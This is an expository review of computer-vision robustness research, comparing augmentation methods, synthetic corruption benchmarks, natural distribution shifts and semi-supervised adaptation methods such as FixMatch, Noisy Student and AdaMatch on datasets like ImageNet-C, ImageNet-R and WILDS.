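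| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Frosted glass | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

Both networks improved on the first three corruptions and got worse on fog and contrast, as the hypothesis predicts. On ImageNet, noise training lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and on contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%. Average accuracy over the nine non-noise corruptions tested hardly changed (53.5% to 53.7%), because gains on others, such as frosted glass, offset these losses.

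Yin and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off with more varied augmentation. AutoAugment with its brightness and contrast operations removed improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10 corruption except pixelation.

### What each account explains

Only the frequency account explains why augmentation can do harm. Yin and colleagues chose the noise strength for each batch at random from a range starting at zero, so some training images were almost unaltered. The minimal sample distance to fog should therefore be about the same for their noise training as for ordinary training, so it does not explain the 18-point loss.

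The frequency account may also explain the results for style transfer. Training on repainted photographs improves accuracy on ImageNet-C, even though the photographs resemble none of its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that replacing texture helps mainly against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

Minimal sample distance is better than the frequency account at distinguishing between corruptions that affect similar frequencies. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise both contain a lot of high frequencies, so under the frequency account, training on one should help with the other. It did not in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

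The frequency account also does not hold for fog. Yin and colleagues trained with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the information in natural images. Another possible reason is that noise with the frequencies of fog still does not look like fog. Minimal sample distance could in principle detect that difference, but it failed to predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

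Yin's results may not apply to every network either. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture.

### Results on newer networks

Augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on the original corruptions (C) and the dissimilar ones (C-bar). The table shows a Wide ResNet's gains in accuracy over crops and flips, in percentage points. TrivialAugment chooses at random from the same kinds of operation as AutoAugment, and Random Erasing covers part of the image, like Cutout.

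| Training method | CIFAR-10 (C / C-bar) | CIFAR-100 (C / C-bar) | TinyImageNet (C / C-bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 / 12.0 | 14.9 / 11.7 | 11.5 / 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 / 13.8 | 16.9 / 12.0 | 15.0 / 6.4 |
| Random Erasing | 1.3 / 7.9 | 0.7 / 5.7 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| mixup and CutMix | 3.1 / 9.8 | 4.9 / 11.4 | 5.7 / 7.1 |

AugMix and TrivialAugment gain less on the dissimilar corruptions than on the original ones, as expected. But mixup with CutMix gains more on the dissimilar corruptions, and so does Random Erasing on both CIFAR datasets. Similarity may explain this result too, because the dissimilar corruptions for CIFAR include lines, checkerboards and sparkles, which hide parts of the image much as erasing and pasting do. Random Erasing would probably have seemed useless if tested only on the original corruptions.

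Siedel and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on TinyImageNet. A combination of TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise raised its accuracy by 3.1 points on the original corruptions and 1.6 on the dissimilar ones. For a ResNeXt trained from scratch, the gains were 12.8 and 6.0 points. Pretraining made the gains much smaller, but in both networks the gain on dissimilar corruptions was about half the gain on the original ones. These figures come from the best of three runs, so small differences are unreliable. The transformer's pretraining was also modest by current standards. Networks pretrained on web images may have seen many of these corruptions already, so researchers have since built a harder set, LAION-C, for them.

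## Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

Programs generated all the corruptions in the experiments so far, including those in ImageNet-C-bar. In practice, photographs differ from the training data for other reasons, such as a new camera, a street in another country or a different style of picture. Findings from two papers appear to conflict on whether training that helps on ImageNet-C also helps with these natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that it mostly does not, while Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that it often does.

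### A test of 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, most of them corruptions at different severities. Besides the 78 ordinary networks that define the baseline, the collection included 86 networks with some robustness technique, such as augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The natural shifts were of three kinds:

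- New collections of images. Besides ImageNetV2, these include ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two sets of single video frames, one from the dataset ImageNet-Vid and one from YouTube.
- Neighbouring video frames. For each of those single frames, the test adds up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. If the network misclassifies any of them, the whole group counts as an error.
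- ImageNet-A, the photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

The table gives the correlation between networks' robustness to corruptions and their effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning accuracy beyond what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. It covers all networks except the ordinary ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that corruption robustness perfectly predicts effective robustness.

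| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid | 0.61 |
| Single frames from YouTube | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 0.35 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural shifts. This conclusion fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet well, but the correlations for video frames are moderate.

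Even a high correlation would not prove that training on a corruption helps. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on the new image collections better than average robustness over all corruptions did. Yet networks trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those collections. A network trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but on neighbouring video frames it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

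A few augmentations did help on the YouTube frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than one with standard training, with an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Training on images with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points, with an effective robustness of 3.6 points. The benefit did not extend consistently to the other natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues do not establish why. Online video is usually heavily compressed, so training on compressed images may have suited this test.

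Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2 the gains were small: 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 points for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 points for a large EfficientNet that used 300 million additional photographs. Extra data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million photographs had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

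Taori and colleagues tested whether the amount of data matters by training networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, or on 125 to 500 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. Diversity may therefore matter more than quantity, although they tested only datasets smaller than ImageNet.

### Adversarial training on video frames

Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than the baseline predicts on neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid, with an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. This makes them look like another exception, but they were much less accurate to begin with. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 62.4% on ImageNet, while an ordinary one reaches about 76%.

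Relative robustness takes this cost into account. For the ResNet-50 versions it averaged −8.5 points, as mentioned earlier, against an effective robustness of +4.3. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, the two numbers fit together as follows:

loss predicted from lower accuracy on single frames: −12.8 points
effective robustness: +4.3 points
relative robustness: −12.8 + 4.3 = −8.5 points

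Adversarial training made the predictions steadier from frame to frame, but this steadiness recovered only a third of the accuracy that the training had lost. On the YouTube frames, the averages were +3.9 and −0.7 points, so the losses and gains nearly cancelled out.

### Four new test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that existing tests changed several things at once, such as the time, place and camera, without recording which. They built four new test sets, two of which vary one recorded property at a time:

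- **ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The instructions for ImageNet's original annotators had excluded such pictures. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators then selected the correct results, and graduate students checked them.
- **Real Blurry Images** contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers found them on Flickr by adding the word "blurry" to the name of the class.
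- **StreetView StoreFronts** contains shopfronts cropped from Google StreetView, in 20 types of business such as bakeries and pharmacies. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the year (2017 or 2018), the camera (an older system) or the country (France).
- **DeepFashion Remixed** contains photographs of clothing. All 48,000 training images show clothes at medium size and partly hidden, from the side or back, without zoom. Each of eight test sets changes one of these properties. A photograph can show several garments, so the network has to give every label that applies.

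The table shows error rates for the first three datasets. ImageNet-200 is the ordinary ImageNet test set restricted to ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so it gives the in-distribution error. All rows except the last use a ResNet-50.

| Training method | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 58.7% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
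| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 56.9% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 54.3% | – | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered error by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 7.0 points on the blurry photographs. Better in-distribution accuracy cannot explain these gains, because the combination slightly increased error on ordinary images.

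The evidence for AugMix alone is weaker. AugMix lowered ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points, but it also lowered in-distribution error to 7.1%. An ordinary ResNet-101 has the same in-distribution error and an ImageNet-R error of 60.7%, only 1.8 points worse than AugMix. On the blurry photographs, AugMix and the larger ResNet-152 perform almost equally well. Most of AugMix's gain on these two sets could therefore come from the usual benefit of a more accurate network.

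On the shopfront images, error roughly doubles in France whatever the training method. AugMix lowers error in France by 1.3 points, while style transfer and DeepAugment raise it both there and on images like those used for training. Changing the camera or year raises an ordinary network's error by at most 1.4 points, so augmentation had little added error to reduce. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shopfronts and buildings look noticeably different, but they could find no consistent visible sign of the camera or year. They could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentations on it. A larger network or more pretraining might have done better in France.

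On DeepFashion Remixed, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean average precision of 77.6 on clothing photographed under the training conditions and averaged 55.1 on the eight altered sets. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, and style transfer raised them to 80.2 and 57.1. Both methods helped on the altered sets, but slightly less than under the training conditions. A ResNet-152 improved about as much without these augmentations, scoring 80.0 and 57.1.

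One augmentation in this experiment, Random Erasure, directly imitated a shift in the test. It deletes rectangles from the training images, much as a bag or an arm might hide part of a coat. Random Erasure raised the score on heavily occluded clothing from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer, which does not cover any part of the image, raised it to 43.2.

### Do the two papers contradict each other?

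Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that robustness techniques cannot help with natural shifts. They were responding to an early version of the study by Taori and colleagues, which covered only ImageNetV2 and video frames. In the later version, which includes ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues say more cautiously that robustness techniques are often, but not always, ineffective on natural shifts.

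That later version also tests the published DeepAugment networks. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, close to the 10.7-point drop in error that Hendrycks and colleagues report. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment provided no effective robustness. The two groups therefore get similar results when they test the same method on the same shift, and their general conclusions differ mainly because they chose different shifts.

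ImageNetV2 might not be a good test of augmentation. Its photographs come from a repeat of ImageNet's original collection procedure, so they show no obvious change in style or image quality that augmentation could prepare a network for. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in the dataset's construction reduces the accuracy drop from 11–14% to 3.6%.

The papers still disagree about ImageNet-C. Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. This is too strong, because ImageNet-C greatly overstated the size of the gains. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered average error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur from 65% to 45%, but lowered error on real blurry photographs only from 58.7% to 51.7%, about a third as much. The real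 set also contains only 1,000 photographs, so it cannot reliably separate methods that differ by a point or less.

How well results on ImageNet-C predict results on ImageNet-R depends on which networks are compared. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 across all non-standard networks, but 0.76 across those with robustness techniques other than adversarial training, a group that includes the augmentation methods. ImageNet-C can therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between augmentations when the expected shift resembles ImageNet-R, but it is a poor guide for comparing augmentation with extra data or adversarial training.

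Extra data can help far more than augmentation on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered a large ResNeXt's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, while training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered it to 47.9%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so ImageNet-R may not be a real shift for the pretrained network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many labelled images as the standard ImageNet training set, reduced a ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points.

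The order is reversed on ImageNet-A, where the same pretraining raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment and AugMix together reached only 3.9%. A network can evidently become more robust to one natural shift without improving much on another.

### Does augmentation help only when texture changes?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps when a shift changes texture or other local image statistics, such as sharpness and noise, as in the renditions and blurry photographs. They suggest it does not help when the shift changes the content or where the photo was taken, as in the French shopfronts.

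Style transfer provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. It replaces the texture of the training images, and it lowered ImageNet-R error by 5.4 points even though it raised in-distribution error by a point, so the gain is unlikely to be a side effect of better overall accuracy. However, *CNS-Bench* (2025), which presents a benchmark of gradually increasing shifts, notes that ImageNet-R also contains large changes in shape and perspective. A cartoon dog, for example, may have an enormous head as well as no fur. The dataset therefore doesn't isolate texture, and some of the remaining errors probably have other causes.

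*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) examined many ImageNet networks and found no general rule that relying more on shape makes them more robust. The only regular pattern was that networks with a stronger preference for shape over texture had lower in-distribution accuracy. The paper also supports earlier evidence that this preference does not improve results on ImageNet-C. Augmentations that change texture may therefore work for some other reason, such as exposing the network to a wider range of images.

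Augmentation doesn't always help with shifts that change local image statistics. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different settings for light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Photographs of the same picture have the same objects and composition but differ in brightness, noise and sharpness.

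Baek and colleagues conclude that existing digital augmentations do not cover the lighting and camera shifts in ImageNet-ES, which suggests that augmentation does not help with local image statistics in general. Adding photographs taken under varied lighting and camera settings to the training data, on top of the usual augmentations, improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

AugMix's choice of operations may be part of the reason. It leaves out brightness and contrast, which keeps the ImageNet-C test fair but also removes the operations most similar to a change in lighting. Someone training a network for actual use has no reason to leave them out.

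The evidence for the other half of the explanation, that augmentation does not help with content or place, is limited. The shopfronts provide only one comparison between regions. DeepFashion Remixed differs from the other datasets in its task as well as its shifts, because each image can have several labels. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the researchers behind these datasets, reports that almost all previous robustness techniques failed to carry over to multi-label tasks. The task, rather than viewpoint or size, could therefore explain the weak results. But the thesis's observation probably rests partly on DeepFashion Remixed itself, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

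### ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested augmentation on changes in background, texture and material. It used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to combine objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Typical prompts were "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a knitted backpack".

CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, classified about 94% to 96% of these images correctly. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. People then removed images that did not show the intended object. The final set has 4,835 images, 3,764 of which vary the background.

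The table compares ResNet-50 networks, including one trained with the adversarial noise method by Rusak and colleagues.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.82% | 81.74 | 10.22% |
| Style transfer | 63.42% | 78.45 | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 66.88% | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| Adversarial noise training | 65.95% | 76.74 | 10.09% |
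| DeepAugment | 66.54% | 70.31 | 9.37% |

Compared with ordinary training, DeepAugment lowers mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 11.4 points but is 0.85 points less accurate on ImageNet-D. None of the four methods improves accuracy on ImageNet-D, although three raise it on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent robustness to the changes in ImageNet-D.

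The result is fairly good evidence that these augmentations do not help with unusual backgrounds, but weak evidence that they do harm, because 0.85 points is only about 41 images. Accuracy is also hard to interpret because the dataset includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. All the networks in the table therefore start from very low accuracy, and small differences might partly reflect how closely each one resembles that ResNet-50.

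ImageNet-D is also not a natural shift, because a program generated its images. It also doesn't refute the idea that augmentation helps when texture changes. More than three quarters of the images vary the background, and the comparison pools them with the 498 that vary texture, so the overall result could easily hide a gain on the texture images.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has looked mainly at whether synthetic tests predict results on real data. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. They trained the networks on the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, then tested them on Cityscapes images with the usual 15 corruptions and on ACDC, which has similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

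The average score over all synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real images. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow looks quite different from real snow to a person, but it predicts which networks will cope with real snow. Artificial fog predicts results in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicts them better. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this is because the frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture over the scene.

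They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones overall. But they correlated raw scores rather than effective robustness, so the result may arise partly because better networks score higher on both tests. They also compared trained networks without varying augmentation, so the study can't show whether training on artificial snow would help in real snow.

One response to such doubts is to make synthetic weather more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for estimating the number of people in a photograph, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match real images. For each type of weather, it uses two properties that distinguish real bad-weather photographs from clear ones. The artificial version's values for these properties must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper acknowledges that this checks only appearance, not whether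 the networks that do best in artificial weather also do best in real weather.

Most of the experiments by Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues used convolutional networks, but the difference between synthetic and natural shifts also appears in vision transformers. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares transformers trained from scratch, transformers fine-tuned after pretraining, and distilled transformers, which learn from a pretrained network's attention patterns. The methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts: on ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, the one trained from scratch 72.2%, and the distilled ones about 71%.

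The scores for fine-tuning and training from scratch come from one run each, so their exact order on ImageNet-C is uncertain. The second half of training raised one distilled network's score from 64.5% to 70.7%, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst methods. Comparing training methods on ImageNet-C can therefore be misleading if some networks have not finished training.

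## Does consistency training on unlabelled data help under real shifts?

A hospital with a new scanner soon has thousands of unlabelled images from it, which consistency training can use directly. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether unlabelled data helps under eight real shifts. Most methods did no better than training on labelled data alone, and the only clear gains were on two image datasets.

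### WILDS 2.0

Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets in WILDS, the collection of real-life shifts by Koh and colleagues. The labelled data and the scoring stay the same. The data come from different domains, such as hospitals or reviewers, which have four roles:

- Source domains supply the labelled training data.
- Validation domains supply labelled data for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
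- Target domains supply the labelled test data.
- Extra domains have no labelled data.

Unlabelled examples can come from any of these, depending on what is realistic for the task. Those from target domains are separate from the test examples. The table shows which ones Sagawa and colleagues used.

| Task | What shifts | Unlabelled examples used |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 600,030 (target) |
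| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 173,208 (target) |
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 819,120 (extra) |
| Wealth of an area in satellite images | Country | 55,275 (target) |
| Wheat heads in photographs of fields | Place and time | 8,997 (target) |
| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular structure | 517,048 (target) |
| Toxicity of online comments | Group mentioned | 1,551,515 (extra) |
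| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewer | 268,761 (target) |

For each method and dataset, Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings, kept the one that did best on the validation domains, and repeated the training with it three to ten times. They never used target labels for tuning. They gave methods that used unlabelled data about twice as much computation as plain training.

### Tumours, land use and animals

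The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. All methods except the first use RandAugment and Cutout on the labelled images. Like FixMatch, Pseudo-Label generates new labels for the unlabelled images in every batch, but it generates them from strongly augmented copies. SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining, explained below.

| Method | Tumours (accuracy) | Land use (accuracy in the worst region) | Animals (F1, averaged over species) |
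|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 30.6 (1.1) |
| Plain training with augmentation | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | 30.3 (0.4) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| Plain training with true labels for the unlabelled images | – | 58.7 (1.4) | 44.0 (2.3) |

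On tumour images, augmentation alone gained 11 points, probably because its colour changes resemble differences in staining between hospitals. Noisy Student added 4.7 points. That gain is smaller than the spread between runs of plain training, so some of those runs would beat Noisy Student's average. But Noisy Student's results varied much less between runs, which matters to a hospital that will use only one network.

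At the new hospital, FixMatch scored about the same as plain training without augmentation and 11 points below plain training with augmentation, so learning from its pseudo-labels cancelled out the benefit of augmenting the labelled images. At the original hospitals, FixMatch was slightly more accurate than augmented plain training (91.3% against 90.6%), so anyone who tested only there would have chosen FixMatch.

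On land use, true labels for the unlabelled images would have raised accuracy by 24 points. Noisy Student raised it by 3, while FixMatch and Pseudo-Label again did worse than plain training with augmentation.

None of the methods improved the identification of animal species, where the unlabelled images came from extra cameras rather than the target cameras. Adding the true labels for these images raised the score by nearly 12 points, so the images do contain useful information. The methods may have failed partly because 13% of the extra images show species missing from the labelled training and test images. Any pseudo-label for these is wrong, whereas the run with true labels left them out.

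### Regression, detection and text

For wealth, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse. It was 0.49 for plain training with augmentation, 0.45 for SwAV, 0.42 for Noisy Student and 0.30 for FixMatch, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11. The last three methods also scored lower than plain training in-distribution, so the change of country can't be the only problem. Most of them were developed for classifying ordinary colour photographs, whereas this task predicts a number from images with seven channels.

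Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on photographs of wheat fields, because cropping can cut off the wheat heads that the network must find. On these photographs, Noisy Student scored 49.3 and plain training 50.5, a difference well within the spread between runs. Pseudo-Label scored 42.7. On molecules, also without augmentation, plain training scored 28.3, Noisy Student 27.5 and Pseudo-Label 19.7.

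Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation in their text experiments and ran neither FixMatch nor Noisy Student, so they did not test consistency training on text. Pseudo-Label scored 66.9% on toxic comments and 52.3% on reviews, compared with 66.6% and 54.2% for plain training. Further pretraining on the unlabelled texts did not help either.

Even perfect pseudo-labels would have improved results on these texts by only 2 to 3 points. True labels for 2.9 million reviews by other people raised accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 54.2% to 54.7%. A shortage of labels therefore does not seem to be the main difficulty with unusual reviewers.

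### How Noisy Student works

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, developed the method for very large collections of unlabelled photographs:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the labelled images.
2. Let the finished teacher label the unlabelled images, without distorting them.
3. Train a second network, the student, on both sets. The student is at least as large as the teacher, and its training includes noise from RandAugment, dropout and randomly skipped layers.
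4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

As with FixMatch's strong copies, the distortion gives the student something new to learn. In one experiment, using Noisy Student with 130 million unlabelled images raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. Removing augmentation from the unlabelled images lowered this to 84.6%, and removing all the noise lowered it to 84.3%. Adding noise to the teacher lowered it to 84.4%.

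With their largest network, Xie, Luong and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7% and lowered mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 42.5 to 28.3. The unlabelled images came from a collection of 300 million photographs, so greater variety in the training data may explain much of the gain. RandAugment also includes brightness and contrast changes, which overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

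### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a new hospital's stain makes healthy tissue look darker, and the network gives a healthy sample a 96% chance of being a tumour. With a confidence threshold of 95%, FixMatch then trains the network to classify a strongly altered copy of that sample as a tumour. This also raises the tumour probability for similar samples, so one that was at 93% may now pass the threshold with the same wrong label. The labelled images can't correct the mistake if none of them has this stain.

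Researchers call this confirmation bias. The threshold offers limited protection, because a network's confidence is especially unreliable on unfamiliar data.

Noisy Student's teacher can make the same initial mistake, and the student will learn it. But the teacher's labels stay fixed while the student trains, so the error can grow only between rounds, not from batch to batch. Sagawa and colleagues ran two rounds. The teacher has also finished training before it labels anything, whereas FixMatch starts labelling with a network that has learned little. Xie, Luong and colleagues report that methods like FixMatch worked less well on ImageNet in preliminary tests, which they attribute to these poor early labels.

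Sagawa and colleagues likewise suggest that constant relabelling may have hurt FixMatch on WILDS. They did not test this separately, and Noisy Student differed from FixMatch in other ways, such as using dropout and no confidence threshold.

*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that stronger pretraining does not remove the hospital shift. It uses the same tumour data with DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on unlabelled images. In its first run, the loss on held-out images from the original hospitals kept falling through all eight epochs, although by then the network had overfitted to features of those hospitals. The paper chooses between candidate networks using pseudo-labels from a separate, frozen network, so the candidates' errors can't feed back into the labels.

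### Photographs, sketches and AdaMatch

The same methods did much better on DomainNet, a dataset of objects in six styles. With labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, Sagawa and colleagues measured these accuracies on sketches:

| Method | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Plain training with augmentation | 35.9% |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1% |
| SwAV pretraining | 38.2% |
| Noisy Student | 39.7% |
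| FixMatch | 50.2% |

FixMatch worked on DomainNet, so a faulty implementation probably did not cause its failure on WILDS. Its success also shows that relabelling in every batch is not always harmful. However, Sagawa and colleagues followed common practice on DomainNet and chose the settings using labelled sketches, which they would not have in real use. This probably inflates the gains, although a 14-point gain seems too large to come from tuning alone.

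Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, adapted FixMatch to shifts with three changes:

- **Mixed batches.** If a network rescales its intermediate values batch by batch, an image's output depends on the other images in the batch. AdaMatch runs the labelled images through the network twice, once alone and once together with target images, and trains on a random mixture of the two outputs.
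- **A relative threshold.** The confidence threshold is 0.9 times the network's average confidence on labelled images. If that average is 0.8, the threshold is 0.72.
- **Distribution alignment.** AdaMatch adjusts the predictions for target images so that each class is about as common as in the predictions for labelled images.

Alignment directly counteracts the spread of a wrong label. Suppose the network's predictions average 50% tumour on the old hospitals' images but 80% on the new one's. A new image with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for tumour and healthy becomes

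(0.9 × 0.5/0.8, 0.1 × 0.5/0.2) = (0.5625, 0.25)

Rescaled to add up to 1, the values are about (0.69, 0.31), and the larger one no longer passes a threshold of 0.72. But if 80% of the new hospital's images really show tumours, the correction causes errors. This could be a problem for camera traps, because some species are much more common at one site than at another.

Berthelot and colleagues trained networks from scratch on all 30 pairs of DomainNet styles. Average target accuracy was 18.9% for a baseline trained on source labels, 20.8% for FixMatch with alignment, 23.9% for Noisy Student and 28.7% for AdaMatch. A network with all the labels reached 65.9%, so AdaMatch closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and that network. In a separate test on six pairs, removing alignment lowered AdaMatch's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.7%, far more than removing either of its other changes.

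Noisy Student beat FixMatch here, while Sagawa and colleagues found that FixMatch did better on sketches. Their sketch networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given FixMatch better early pseudo-labels. But their land-use networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and FixMatch did not help there.

### Why contrastive pretraining can transfer

Contrastive pretraining needs no pseudo-labels, so it avoids this feedback. It trains a network to form similar internal representations of two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar representations of copies of different images. The network then learns the classes from labelled source images.

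Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, explain why this can work on a target domain without labels. Their example has labelled sketches and unlabelled photographs of clocks and butterflies. Alterations can blur the difference between two images: removing colour makes a photograph look more like a sketch, and a small crop may no longer show which object it came from. Four numbers describe how likely two images are to be altered copies of the same original:

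- ρ for images of the same class and style
- α for the same class in different styles
- β for different classes in the same style
- γ for different classes in different styles

The account requires ρ to be larger than α and β, and α and β to be larger than γ. The second condition means that an alteration should be less likely to turn a clock photograph into a butterfly sketch than into a clock sketch or a butterfly photograph. These requirements are weaker than the assumption in the theorem behind Unsupervised Data Augmentation that alterations never change the class.

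Apart from a constant, the network can learn three features, and the strength of each depends on these numbers:

style (sketch or photograph): ρ + β − α − γ
class (clock or butterfly): ρ + α − β − γ
mixed (clock sketches and butterfly photographs against the rest): ρ + γ − α − β

Suppose the network can keep only two features. With relative values of ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 1, style has strength 10, class has 8 and the mixed feature has 4, so the network keeps style and class. A classifier trained on sketches then uses the class feature, which also works for photographs. Swapping the values of α and γ reduces the strength of class to 4 and raises that of the mixed feature to 8, so the network keeps the mixed feature instead of class. The classifier still gets every sketch right but gets every photograph wrong.

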